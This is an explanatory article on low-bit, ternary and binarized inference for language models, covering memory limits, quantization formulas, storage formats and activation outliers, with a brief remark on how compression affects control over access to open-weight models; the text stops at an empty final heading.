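# Low-bit and binarized neural network inference, and what it does to control over access to AI models

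## How a language model is stored and run, and why memory is the limit

Low-bit inference means running a neural network whose learned numbers take up one to four bits each instead of the usual sixteen. This matters most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because most personal devices cannot hold them at their original size. In a binarized network, the extreme case, each learned number has only two possible values. A language model compressed that far needs roughly a sixteenth of the memory, which is enough to move some models from a data centre to a laptop or phone. Engineers value low-bit inference because it lowers costs and improves privacy. It matters to policymakers because several ways of controlling who uses AI were developed when capable models ran only on equipment that few people owned.

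### Weights, activations and tokens

A language model computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the last layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes through the model.

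A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. A "27B" model has 27 billion of them. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input, and the software can discard most of them once the next layer has used them.

Nearly all the weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers, and nearly all the work consists of multiplying a matrix by a vector of activations. Each row of the matrix gives one output number:

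y₁ = w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + … + w₁ₙxₙ

Here the x's are the incoming activations and the w's are the weights in the first row. Each weight in the matrix is used in one multiplication and one addition. In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the models measured in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026), a typical matrix turns 3,584 activations into 18,944, so it has about 68 million weights. Each of the model's 28 layers has three matrices of that size, plus some smaller ones.

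Those large matrices belong to the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each position in the text separately and holds about two thirds of a typical model's weights. The other part, attention, combines information from different positions. Models built from such layers are called transformers, and almost every current language model is a transformer or a close relative.

### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

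A language model processes a request in two phases. During prefill, it can process the whole prompt at once because all the prompt's tokens are already available. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each decoding step must wait for the previous one to finish, since each new token is part of the next step's input.

Attention needs two vectors for every earlier token, a key and a value. The keys determine how much each earlier token counts for the current one, and the values carry the content that attention mixes in. Recomputing them for the entire text at every step would be wasteful, so the software stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size for one user at 16 bits:

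2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × 2 bytes

Meta's Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads (parallel units within the attention part) and a head dimension of 128, so its key-value cache takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. The first 2 counts keys and values, and the last 2 is the number of bytes per stored number. After 4,096 tokens the cache takes 537 MB. At 128K tokens, a length this model was not originally built for, it would take 17.2 GB, more than the 16 GB its weights take. The older Llama 2 7B, in which every head has its own keys and values, needs about four times as much cache memory per token.

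Shrinking the weights does not shrink the cache. A model with very small weights can still run out of memory on a phone when processing a long document, unless its designers have dealt with the cache separately.

### Sixteen bits, and fewer

A bit is a single binary digit, eight bits make a byte, and a gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different patterns. The usual 16-bit formats divide the bits into a sign, an exponent and some digits, as in scientific notation. At two bytes per weight, every billion weights takes 2 GB, so GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, takes 350 GB.

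Quantization rounds each of these finely graded numbers to one of a short list of permitted values. If only multiples of 0.1 are permitted, the weights 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04 become 0.3, −0.1 and 0. The file then needs to hold only the integers 3, −1 and 0 and one shared scale of 0.1. With n bits per weight, the list can have 2ⁿ values, so four bits allow 16 and one bit allows two. The rounding introduces errors that pass from layer to layer.

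Post-training quantization converts a trained model's weights to fewer bits, with little or no further training. Anyone who has the weights can do it, usually at a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

Quantization-aware training computes with rounded weights during training, so the model can learn to compensate for the rounding. It takes more computation than ordinary training but typically gives a better model than rounding the weights afterwards (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026, *1-Bit Wonder*).

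Researchers disagree about how much better one method is than the other, and about how much quality either loses at one or two bits. Maskey and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to measurement. Many studies on both sides scored models on how well they predict text, and few assessed the quality of the text they write.

### Why reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic

In each decoding step, the processor fetches the weights from memory and uses each for one multiplication and one addition. For the next token, it has to fetch them all again. Keeping the weights on the processor chip would avoid this, but the fast memory there is far too small. According to Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, the chip makers Cerebras and Groq tried to build processors with enough on-chip memory to need no other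 kind, but language models became too large for it and both companies later had to add external memory.

Decoding for one user takes two operations per 16-bit (two-byte) weight, or about one operation per byte fetched from memory. Every processor has a break-even point, equal to its peak arithmetic speed divided by the speed at which its memory delivers data. Below that point, memory limits its speed. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) puts the break-even point at about 206 operations per byte for Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI computing). The arithmetic units are therefore idle nearly all the time during single-user decoding, and a chip with twice the arithmetic speed but the same memory would generate text no faster.

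During prefill, the processor applies each weight it reads from memory to every token in the prompt. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, this takes the ratio of operations to bytes well past break-even, and arithmetic becomes the limit. For the Qwen3 model, *FengHuang* (2025) reports that decoding moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill does.

Companies that serve many customers can avoid part of the problem by decoding for dozens of users together, so that one fetch of the weights yields a token for each user. The KV caches can't be shared like this, because each conversation has its own. Someone running a model alone on a laptop has no other users to share the fetch with, so memory limits private use more than commercial use.

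Fewer bits per weight help this lone user because the model takes up less room and each pass has less to read. In theory, the gain in reading continues down to 1 bit. A 4-bit weight is half a byte, which gives four operations per byte, and a 1-bit weight gives sixteen, still far short of 206. But reading sets only a minimum time per token. Chen found that slow cards come close to that minimum, while fast data-centre cards do not because fixed software delays hold them up.

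A mixture-of-experts model, a popular design, sends each token through only some of its weights. Mixtral 8×7B, from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion for any one token. It has to read about as much per token as a 13-billion-weight model, but all of its weights have to stay in memory, where they take up 93.4 GB at 16 bits each.

The arithmetic speed of GPUs has grown faster than their memory bandwidth, the rate at which data arrives from memory. Ma and Patterson calculate that between 2012 and 2022, the speed of Nvidia's GPUs on 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

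### Open weights and hosted models

This is useful only to someone who has the weights. OpenAI has never published GPT-3's weights. Customers send text to OpenAI's servers through a website or a programming interface (an API) and get text back. The model file stays with OpenAI, which can read the requests, refuse some of them, close an account or withdraw the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Free programs such as llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov released in March 2023, load the weights and run the model. Running a model on hardware the user controls, with no provider involved, is called local inference. Once the weights are downloaded, the model works without an internet connection, and its publisher cannot recall it.

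People can download a 54 GB model and store it on disk without trouble, but the model runs at a useful speed only if its weights are in working memory, and personal devices have much less memory than disk space.

### 27 billion weights on a phone, a laptop and a gaming GPU

The raw size of a model in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. For 27 billion weights:

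| Bits per weight | Raw size | 12 GB phone | 16 GB laptop | 8 GB gaming GPU | 16 GB gaming GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | no | no | no | no |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | no | hardly | no | on paper |
| 1 | 3.4 GB | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Actual files are larger because they also contain the shared scales and often some parts at higher precision. *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, in which the low-bit developer PrismML introduces its own compressed version of a Qwen model, gives 18 GB for a good 4-bit build and 3.9 GB for the company's 1-bit version. The 4-bit build averages more than five bits per weight and no longer fits on the 16 GB card.

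An app can use only part of a phone's memory. Apple's iPhone 17 has 8 GB and the iPhone 17 Pro has 12 GB, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 With 9GB RAM Still Won't Support Two New iOS 27* (2026), and Mynet's *iPhone 18 Pro ve iPhone 18 Pro Max’in RAM kapasiteleri belli oldu* reports 12 GB for the iPhone 18 Pro as well. PrismML says a model can use about 6 GB on a 12 GB iPhone, and that has to include the KV cache and activations. PrismML's 1-bit file leaves around 2 GB for them. If a model can also use only half the memory on an 8 GB phone, the same file would leave almost none.

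Laptops with 16 GB of memory became the norm in 2024, but Engadget's *RAM prices are crazy high* (2026) reports that 8 GB models have since returned, including Dell's XPS 13. Engadget's testers found 80% of that laptop's memory, over 6 GB, in use right after Windows started. With that much in use, a 16 GB laptop could not hold 13.5 GB of weights in memory, even without a cache.

A gaming GPU has its own memory, whereas the GPU in Apple's machines shares the system's memory (*RooflineBench*, 2026). Valve, which runs the game store Steam, surveys its users' computers every month. In November 2026, 35% of users had 8 GB of GPU memory, 21% had 12 GB, 17% had 16 GB and only 2% had 24 GB (IT之家, *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布*, 2026). These shares are rough, since the 16 GB group shrank by nine percentage points in a single month, faster than people replace their cards, and HotHardware had already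 suspected in the summer that the survey counts some shared system memory as GPU memory. Even so, very few gamers own a card that would hold the 18 GB build. Llama.cpp can leave some of the layers in the computer's ordinary memory, but the model then runs more slowly.

Private devices are unlikely to have enough memory for the larger files soon. Jacobs's *PC shipments could drop 20% by year's end* reports an estimate from the market researcher IDC that data centres are on course to take 70% of the world's high-end memory chips in 2026. PC makers have responded by selling some machines with less memory than before. If large models run on private devices in the next few years, it will mostly be because the models have been made smaller.

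Some models are too large for most people's hardware even after compression. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights and would take 350 GB even at one bit each. But a 27-billion-weight model at 16 bits used to need roughly an 80 GB data-centre GPU, and most people who wanted to use one had to rent the hardware or go through a provider. Governments and companies could therefore control access through chip sales, data centres and customer accounts. Other rules are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. If compression removes the memory limit, which of the controls that relied on it still work?

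## Reducing each weight to two or three values

A single bit can record only whether a weight is positive or negative. To make one-bit weights usable, the file also stores a shared scale, which restores their typical size. For binary weights, which are −1 or +1 times the scale, the best scale has a short, exact derivation.

### Binary weights: a sign and a scale

Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016), in *XNOR-Net*, worked it out for image-recognition networks. Take a list of n weights, w₁ to wₙ. The task is to find a list b, with every entry −1 or +1, and a positive scale α so that αb is as close as possible to w. The measure of closeness is the squared error:

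J = ‖w − αb‖² = Σ(wᵢ − αbᵢ)²

Multiplying out the square gives three sums:

J = α²Σbᵢ² − 2αΣwᵢbᵢ + Σwᵢ²

Every bᵢ² equals 1, so the first sum is n. The last sum is fixed by the original weights. Only Σwᵢbᵢ depends on the choice of signs, and because α is positive, J is smallest when that sum is largest. Each product wᵢbᵢ is either |wᵢ| or −|wᵢ|, and it is |wᵢ| when bᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ. So b = sign(w), whatever the scale turns out to be. That leaves

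J = nα² − 2αΣ|wᵢ| + Σwᵢ²

The derivative with respect to α is 2nα − 2Σ|wᵢ|, and it reaches zero at

α = (1/n)Σ|wᵢ|

The best scale α is the mean absolute value of the weights. With this scale, the error J is Σwᵢ² − nα², which is n times the variance of the absolute values. Binary rounding therefore loses nothing if all the weights have the same absolute value, and the error grows as their absolute values spread out.

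J counts every weight equally, although an error in a weight that multiplies large activations does more harm to the model's output. Some methods for compressing finished models correct for this. Rastegari and colleagues trained their networks with the binary weights in place, and a binary-weight version of AlexNet, an image classifier with 61 million weights, was as accurate as the original. (The name XNOR-Net belongs to a further version in which the activations are binary too.)

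### Ternary weights and what the zero adds

Ternary weights can also be 0. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*, introduced a ternary language model from Microsoft Research called BitNet b1.58. Its "absmean" rule starts from the mean absolute value of a whole matrix, γ. The rule divides each weight by γ, rounds the result to the nearest integer and clips anything beyond −1 or +1:

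q = max(−1, min(1, round(w/γ)))

The model then uses γq in place of w. In effect, weights smaller than half the average size become 0, and the rest keep only their signs. (A tiny constant added to γ prevents division by zero.)

Here are both rules applied to eight invented weights, whose mean absolute value is 0.5:

| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | w₅ | w₆ | w₇ | w₈ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
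| Original | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 | |
| Binary | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.84 |
| Ternary | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.54 |

The whole improvement comes from the two smallest weights, 0.1 and −0.1, which binary rounding inflates to five times their size. The largest weight, −1.1, contributes 0.36 to the error under either rule. As a share of the sum of the squared weights, 2.84, the error is 30% with two values and 19% with three. For a long list of weights that follow a bell curve, the figures are about 36% and 26%. A model that has not adapted to errors this large usually performs much worse.

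The zero also changes what a row of weights can compute. With binary weights, every input adds to or subtracts from every output at full strength. If only 100 of a row's 3,584 inputs are relevant, the other 3,484 still contribute, and the weights have to be set so that those contributions cancel out. A zero weight removes an input from the sum. Ma and colleagues call this "feature filtering" and say it is why BitNet b1.58 can model language better than its binary predecessor.

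Unlike the binary scale, the absmean scale does not minimise the squared error. For the eight weights above, a scale of 0.7, with −0.3 also rounded to 0, would reduce the error to 0.39. The extra error matters less for BitNet than for a model rounded after training, because BitNet is trained with the rule from the start and its weights can adjust.

Formats with more bits usually set the scale by the largest weight, so that no weights need clipping. This works poorly with three values. In the example, the scale would be 1.1, half the weights would become 0, and the error would be 0.86, slightly worse than with binary weights. Maskey and colleagues switch to the mean absolute value at two bits and below because otherwise most weights would round to zero.

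### Group scales and effective bits

BitNet b1.58 uses one scale for an entire matrix, which may have tens of millions of weights. Most other low-bit formats cut the matrix into groups and give each group its own scale. Since the binary error depends on how much the sizes vary within a group, smaller groups reduce it. But each additional scale takes up space, typically 16 bits. The average cost is

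effective bits per weight = bits per element + (bits per scale ÷ group size)

Splitting the eight example weights into two groups of four would reduce the binary error only from 0.84 to 0.80, while increasing storage from 3 bits per weight to 5. Practical formats use much larger groups. The binary format in PrismML's *Bonsai 8B gguf* has one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights. Each weight is stored as one bit, with 0 meaning minus the scale and 1 meaning plus the scale. Including the scale, storage is 1 + 16/128 = 1.125 bits per weight.

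A list of n ternary weights has 3ⁿ possible combinations. Distinguishing them takes log₂(3ⁿ) bits, or log₂3 ≈ 1.585 bits per weight, hence the name "1.58-bit". Adding one 16-bit scale per 128 weights brings the total to about 1.71 bits per weight. Maskey and colleagues use groups of 64, for a total of 1.25 bits per binary weight and 1.83 per ternary weight.

### Packing three values into whole bits

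Processors work with whole bits, so a single ternary weight cannot be stored in 1.585 bits. The simplest solution is to give each weight two bits and leave one of the four possible patterns unused. In PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 8B gguf*, a group of 128 weights takes 32 bytes for the two-bit codes and 2 bytes for the scale, a total of 34 bytes, or 2.125 bits per weight.

At 2.125 bits per weight, 27 billion weights take 27 × 2.125 ÷ 8 = 7.17 GB, which matches the file size listed in PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*. The company's announcement gives the model's size as 5.9 GB, based on 1.71 bits per weight. PrismML calls this the ideal size, and its software does not yet achieve it. A second version of the file contains the same weights but takes 7.59 GB, because llama.cpp's own ternary format requires a scale for every 64 weights, so each scale is stored twice.

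The difference between 5.9 and 7.2 GB can determine whether a device has enough memory. With a text of about 4,000 tokens, PrismML measured a combined peak of 8.4 GB for the weights, KV cache and working memory, too much for the 8 GB graphics cards most common among gamers. If the weights took up the ideal 5.9 GB, the peak would be about 7.1 GB.

Ternary weights can be packed more densely by storing five in one byte, since their 3⁵ = 243 combinations fit into its 256 patterns. This takes 1.6 bits per weight. A group of 128 does not divide evenly by five and needs 26 bytes, so the practical figure is 1.625 bits, or 1.75 with the scale. The processor can extract two-bit codes from a byte directly, but it has to do extra work to separate five weights stored as one number. Llama.cpp offers ternary formats of both kinds, which its manual page in Debian Linux lists at 1.69 and 2.06 bits per weight.

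Even 1.585 bits is a minimum only if −1, 0 and +1 are equally common. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, counted the values in 29 ternary models and found that zeros made up between 30% and 51.5% of the weights. Their layout, developed at Intel, uses one bit per weight to record whether it is zero and a second bit, for the sign, only if it is not. If z is the share of zeros, the cost is

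1 + (1 − z) = 2 − z bits per weight

The eight example weights, two of them zero, would take 8 + 6 = 14 bits, or 1.75 bits each. On the model with the most zeros, the layout takes 1.485 bits per weight before scales. It is smaller than five-to-a-byte packing when more than 37.5% of the weights are zero, as in 26 of the 29 models.

Bonsai 27B is one of the three exceptions. Its three values are almost equally common, so there is little left to gain from counting them:

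| Format, with one 16-bit scale per 128 weights | Effective bits | 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1.125 | 3.8 GB |
| Ternary, theoretical minimum for equally common values | 1.71 | 5.8 GB |
| Ternary, five weights to a byte | 1.75 | 5.9 GB |
| Ternary, zero bit plus sign bit (at Bonsai 27B's 29.7% zeros) | 1.83 | 6.2 GB |
| Ternary, two bits each | 2.125 | 7.2 GB |

### Choosing the levels by k-means

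All of these formats space their permitted values, or levels, evenly, but most weights lie close to zero and a few lie far from it. K-means, a standard clustering method, moves the levels to where the weights are. It starts with guessed levels, assigns each weight to the nearest one, moves each level to the average of its assigned weights, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

The best four evenly spaced levels placed symmetrically around zero give a squared error of 0.24 for the eight example weights. K-means, run from several starting points, finds the levels −1.1, −0.45, 0 and 0.6, which reduce the error to 0.15. Most of the gain in this small example comes from dropping the symmetry, since an evenly spaced grid shifted off centre would have an error of 0.16. A real format cannot store separate levels for every eight weights. Maskey and colleagues divide each group of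 64 weights by its scale and then find one set of levels for the whole matrix, so the levels take up almost no space.

At two bits, the k-means format used by Maskey and colleagues also has one more level than the usual integer grid. A grid that is symmetric around zero has an odd number of levels, 2ⁿ − 1 for n bits, so one bit pattern goes unused. At four bits that is one pattern in sixteen, but at two bits it is one in four. Only −1, 0 and +1 remain, so what many papers call a 2-bit integer format is really ternary. The fourth level takes more memory, because the k-means format uses 2.25 bits per weight with scales, against 1.83 for tightly packed ternary weights. Maskey and colleagues allowed for this difference in their fits to models of 0.8 to 3.9 billion weights. Models using k-means still predicted text better at every memory budget, and the advantage was largest at about four bits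 and below.

Evenly spaced levels are easier to compute with because a processor can treat them as ordinary integers. It has to look up each learned level in a small table before it can multiply.

### What "2-bit" and "1-bit" labels leave out

The label on a compressed model usually describes the smallest elements in the file, not the average. Qwen's *llama.cpp*, a guide for users of Alibaba's models, explains that one file can mix several formats, for example by storing the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) in a different format from the rest. A good mixture greatly reduces the error while making the file only slightly larger.

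At two bits, keeping some weights at higher precision raises the average more than slightly. About 2.5 billion of Bonsai 27B's 27.3 billion weights are in the embeddings and the output layer. A "2-bit" build that kept only those at 8 bits and stored the rest at 2.06 would already average 2.6 bits per weight. Conventional builds also keep attention matrices at 4 to 8 bits, according to Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B*, which summarises PrismML's white paper.

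PrismML puts a widely used "2-bit" build of the original Qwen model at 2.8 bits per weight and 9.4 GB, about 30% larger than the ternary file, which uses actual two-bit slots. PrismML sells the alternative, so it has a reason to stress this, but llama.cpp's own documentation, as distributed by Debian, shows a similar gap between nominal and actual size. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, that build's format, IQ2_XXS, averages 2.38 bits per weight against a nominal 2.06, and a smaller format, IQ1_S, averages 2.00 against a nominal 1.56.

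The term "1-bit" is used even more loosely. Ma and colleagues use it in their title for ternary weights, which have three possible values and so hold about 1.58 bits each. Their 3-billion-weight model needed 3.55 times less memory than a 16-bit model of the same size, rather than the tenfold saving that 1.58 bits would suggest. The saving was smaller because they stored each weight in two bits and left the embeddings at full precision, and because the total includes working memory.

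Among methods that binarize finished models, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *All for 1-Bit*, counted everything a device would need in order to reconstruct the weights. For BiLLM, a well-known method from 2024, the count goes as follows:

- one bit per weight for the sign
- one bit per weight to record which of two groups it belongs to, since large and small weights get different scales
- seven 16-bit scales and averages for every 128 weights in a row, or 0.875 bits per weight
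- a second sign for each weight in the few columns that matter most, which adds less than 0.01 on average

The total is 2.88 bits per weight. BiLLM's version of an 8-billion-weight Llama model takes 3.75 GB, compared with 1 GB at one bit per weight.

| Label | Build or method | Average bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| "4-bit" | Gemma 4 31B, Google's own low-bit version | 6.0 |
| "4-bit" | Qwen3.6 27B, Q4_K_XL | 5.2 |
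| "2-bit" | Gemma 4 31B, Q2_K_XL | 3.0 |
| "2-bit" | Qwen3.6 27B, IQ2_XXS | 2.8 |
| "1-bit" | STBLLM | 3.50 |
| "1-bit" | HBLLM | 3.25 |
| "1-bit" | BiLLM | 2.88 |
| "1-bit" | ARB-LLM | 2.51 |

The figures for the four "1-bit" methods cover only the large matrices that the methods compress. So does the figure for Zhao and colleagues' method, which they describe as genuinely 1-bit. It does take 1.00 bits per weight in those matrices, including scales. The safest comparison divides the size of the whole file by the number of weights. For the same Llama model, Zhao and colleagues' file takes 1.56 GB, or about 1.55 bits per weight.

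## Binary activations and arithmetic without multiplication

The formats described so far compress the weights but not the activations. A processor running such a model still has to combine each one-bit weight with an activation of 8 or 16 bits. If the activations are binary too, it only has to check whether the two bits match.

### From multiplying to counting

Here are the eight example weights again, with eight invented activations:

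| Weight | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.8 |

At full precision, the output is the sum of the eight products, 2.04.

With binary weights and 16-bit activations, every weight is +0.5 or −0.5. The processor adds or subtracts each activation and multiplies once, by the scale, at the end:

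0.5 × (0.5 − 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.8) = 1.20

Rastegari and colleagues point out that some processors multiply and add in a single step, so leaving out the multiplication gains nothing on those processors.

BitNet b1.58 combines ternary weights with 8-bit activations. It multiplies each activation by 127, divides by the largest absolute value, here 0.8, and rounds to an integer, so 0.5 becomes 79. The two terms with zero weights are skipped, and the rest are added or subtracted as integers: 79 − 32 + 111 + 48 + 95 + 127 = 428. Multiplying this sum by the activation scale, 0.8/127, and the weight scale, 0.5, gives 1.35. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) cites an energy use of 0.1 picojoules for a 32-bit integer addition, compared with 1.5 for a 16-bit floating-point multiplication plus addition.

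If both sides are binary, let the bit 1 stand for +1 and the bit 0 for −1. The product of two such numbers is +1 when their bits match and −1 when they differ. Suppose that p of the n pairs match. Then n − p pairs differ, and the dot product is

a · b = p − (n − p) = 2p − n

Processors have instructions for finding p. XNOR compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they match, and popcount counts the 1s. So

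a · b = 2 · popcount(XNOR(a, b)) − n

For the signs of the eight weights and activations:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight bits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation bits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| XNOR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Six pairs match, so the dot product is 2 × 6 − 8 = 4. The activations also need a scale, which is their mean absolute value, 0.45, so the output is 4 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.90.

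| Weights | Activations | Work per weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | multiply and add | 2.04 |
| Binary | 16-bit | add or subtract | 1.20 |
| Ternary | 8-bit | add or subtract an integer, or skip | 1.35 |
| Binary | Binary | compare two bits and count | 0.90 |

None of the low-bit results is close to 2.04, but the errors have little chance to cancel over only eight terms. The method in the last row is attractive because an ordinary processor can compare 64 pairs of bits at once.

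### Binarized image networks

Researchers first tried this on networks that classify small pictures. Courbariaux and colleagues trained networks with binary weights and activations on three standard datasets, each with ten categories. Their networks nearly matched the best conventional ones they listed only on handwritten digits, with error rates of 0.96% to 1.40%, compared with 0.94%. The error rates were 2.5% to 2.8% on house numbers, compared with 1.7%, and 10% to 11% on small photographs, compared with 7.6%.

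The pixels entering the first layer were not binary, so Courbariaux and colleagues split each 8-bit pixel value into its eight bits, processed each bit separately and added the results with weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. Later work on language models reuses this method.

ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, was much harder. Rastegari and colleagues report how often each network's first guess was right:

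| Network | Full precision | Binary weights | Binary weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 56.8% | 44.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.3% | 60.8% | 51.2% |

Binary weights did not reduce AlexNet's accuracy, but they lowered the newer ResNet-18's by 8.5 points. Binary activations lowered accuracy by another 10 to 13 points in both networks. AlexNet's accuracy of 44.2% was still much higher than the 27.9% that Rastegari and colleagues measured for the earlier method of Courbariaux and colleagues. Much of the gain came from reordering the layers so that the network normalises its activations just before it takes their signs. With the usual order, accuracy was 30.3%.

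XNOR-Net became known for running a single convolution, the basic operation of an image network, 58 times as fast on an ordinary CPU. In theory, a CPU that handles 64 binary operations per clock cycle could run a typical layer 62 times as fast. The 58-fold figure leaves out the time spent allocating and accessing memory, and memory access takes most of the time when a language model writes an answer.

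### Why language models resist

A language model's activations vary widely in size. *RAMP* (2026) reports that activations in Llama-2-7B reach 127 at the last matrix of the attention part, where the median is about 1.3, and 157 at the last matrix of the feed-forward part, where the median is about 1.4.

Many of the large values occur in the same few positions of the vector, called outlier features. By one common definition, a position is an outlier feature if, in nearly every text, its values exceed 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found only 10 outlier features in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B. It also describes a separate phenomenon, "massive activations", which are single extreme values at very few tokens.

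Suppose the fourth activation in the example were −70 instead of −0.7. The true output would rise from 2.04 to 78.27. The sign bits would not change, so the count would still be 4. The shared scale would rise from 0.45 to 9.1, which would shrink the outlier to about an eighth of its size and inflate the activation of −0.1 to −9.1. The binarized output would be 18.2.

Adding a few bits does not solve this. If the largest value sets the scale, a 4-bit format with integers up to 7 has steps of 10, so the other seven activations are all stored as 0. With 8 bits the steps are 0.55, and they are stored as −1, 0 or 1.

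Weights are easier to quantize than activations because they are fixed, so an engineer can study them for hours and give each small group its own scale. Activations differ for every token, so the software has to choose their scale as it runs. *PLoQ* (2026) describes the usual practice as using one scale for a token's whole vector.

Models seem to need extreme values, though it would help if they could do without them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested the theory that these values arise because one channel has to do too many jobs. It gave small models, of up to 290 million weights, a separate, protected channel for their answer. The trained models developed the same outlier, at the first token, inside the new channel.

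### Settling for four bits

Most recent work therefore aims at 4-bit activations. *BitNet a4.8* (Wang, Ma and Wei, 2024) examines where outliers occur in a ternary model with 7 billion weights. The activations entering the attention and feed-forward parts roughly follow a bell curve, and 4 bits are enough for them. The method sets their scale from the mean absolute value instead of the maximum, and clips anything beyond about 2.6 times that mean.

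In both the attention and feed-forward parts, the outliers are concentrated in the inputs to the last matrix, along with many values near zero. BitNet a4.8 keeps these inputs at 8 bits and reduces computation by dropping small values. In the attention part, it drops the half closest to zero. In the feed-forward part, a change to the layer's design makes over 80% of the values exactly zero.

On five question-answering tests, the 7B model averaged 54.74%, compared with 55.09% for BitNet b1.58 with 8-bit activations throughout, a difference well within the margin of error. When Wang and colleagues tried 4-bit integers everywhere, training diverged: the model's errors grew instead of shrinking.

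Dropping values works less well on a server that processes many users together, since the zeros fall in different places for each user. In *BitNet v2*, Wang, Ma and Wei (2025) instead spread the outliers out with a Hadamard transformation. For two numbers it is

(x₁, x₂) → ((x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₁ − x₂)/√2)

This turns (70, 0) into about (49.5, 49.5). Longer lists need the same step on pairs, then on pairs of pairs, until every output is a sum or difference of all the inputs. If a list of n numbers is all zeros except for one value M, every output has size M/√n. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, an outlier of 127 would add or subtract about 2 from each output. The transformation is a rotation, so it loses no information, and it needs only about n log n operations.

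For a model with 16-bit weights, engineers can often build the rotation into the weights. Rotated ternary weights are no longer ternary, so BitNet v2 learns its weights with the rotation already in place. Wang and colleagues also applied two existing rotation methods to a finished ternary model with 1.3 billion weights. The better one had a perplexity of 19.8, against 11.3 for BitNet v2. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 11 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens.)

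With 4-bit activations, the 7B version of BitNet v2 averaged 58.30% on six tests, against 58.73% with 8-bit activations. Without the rotation, 4-bit training diverged again. All these 7B models were trained on only 100 billion tokens, which is little by current standards, and longer training tends to produce more outliers. The gap was still small in the one longer test, where a 2-billion-weight BitNet a4.8 trained on 2 trillion tokens scored 60.05%, against 60.22% with 8-bit activations.

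BitNet has to be trained from scratch. *LBLLM* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing model and retrains it briefly on 16 million tokens, using a single GPU. It trains the low-bit weights first, with the activations at full precision, then rounds the activations to 4 bits and adjusts the scales. Training both at once compounded the errors and made the model useless. LBLLM also learns where the dense middle of the activation distribution ends and the outliers begin, and uses a different step size on each side.

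The resulting model is much worse than the original. Llama-2-7B's average on six tests falls from 63.7% to 54.9%, and Llama-3-8B's falls from 74.2% to 56.9%. Song and colleagues call this binarization, but like BiLLM, the method uses a second bit per weight for grouping, so each weight takes two bits, not counting scales.

In LBLLM's predecessor, *Achieving Binary Weight and Activation for LLMs Using Post-Training Quantization* (2025), Song, Wang and colleagues split each 4-bit activation into four 1-bit channels, much as Courbariaux and colleagues had split pixels. They also kept a few extra channels at higher precision. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 8.9 with these extra channels, slightly better than LBLLM's 9.2, and 244 without them.

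### Results at one, four and six bits

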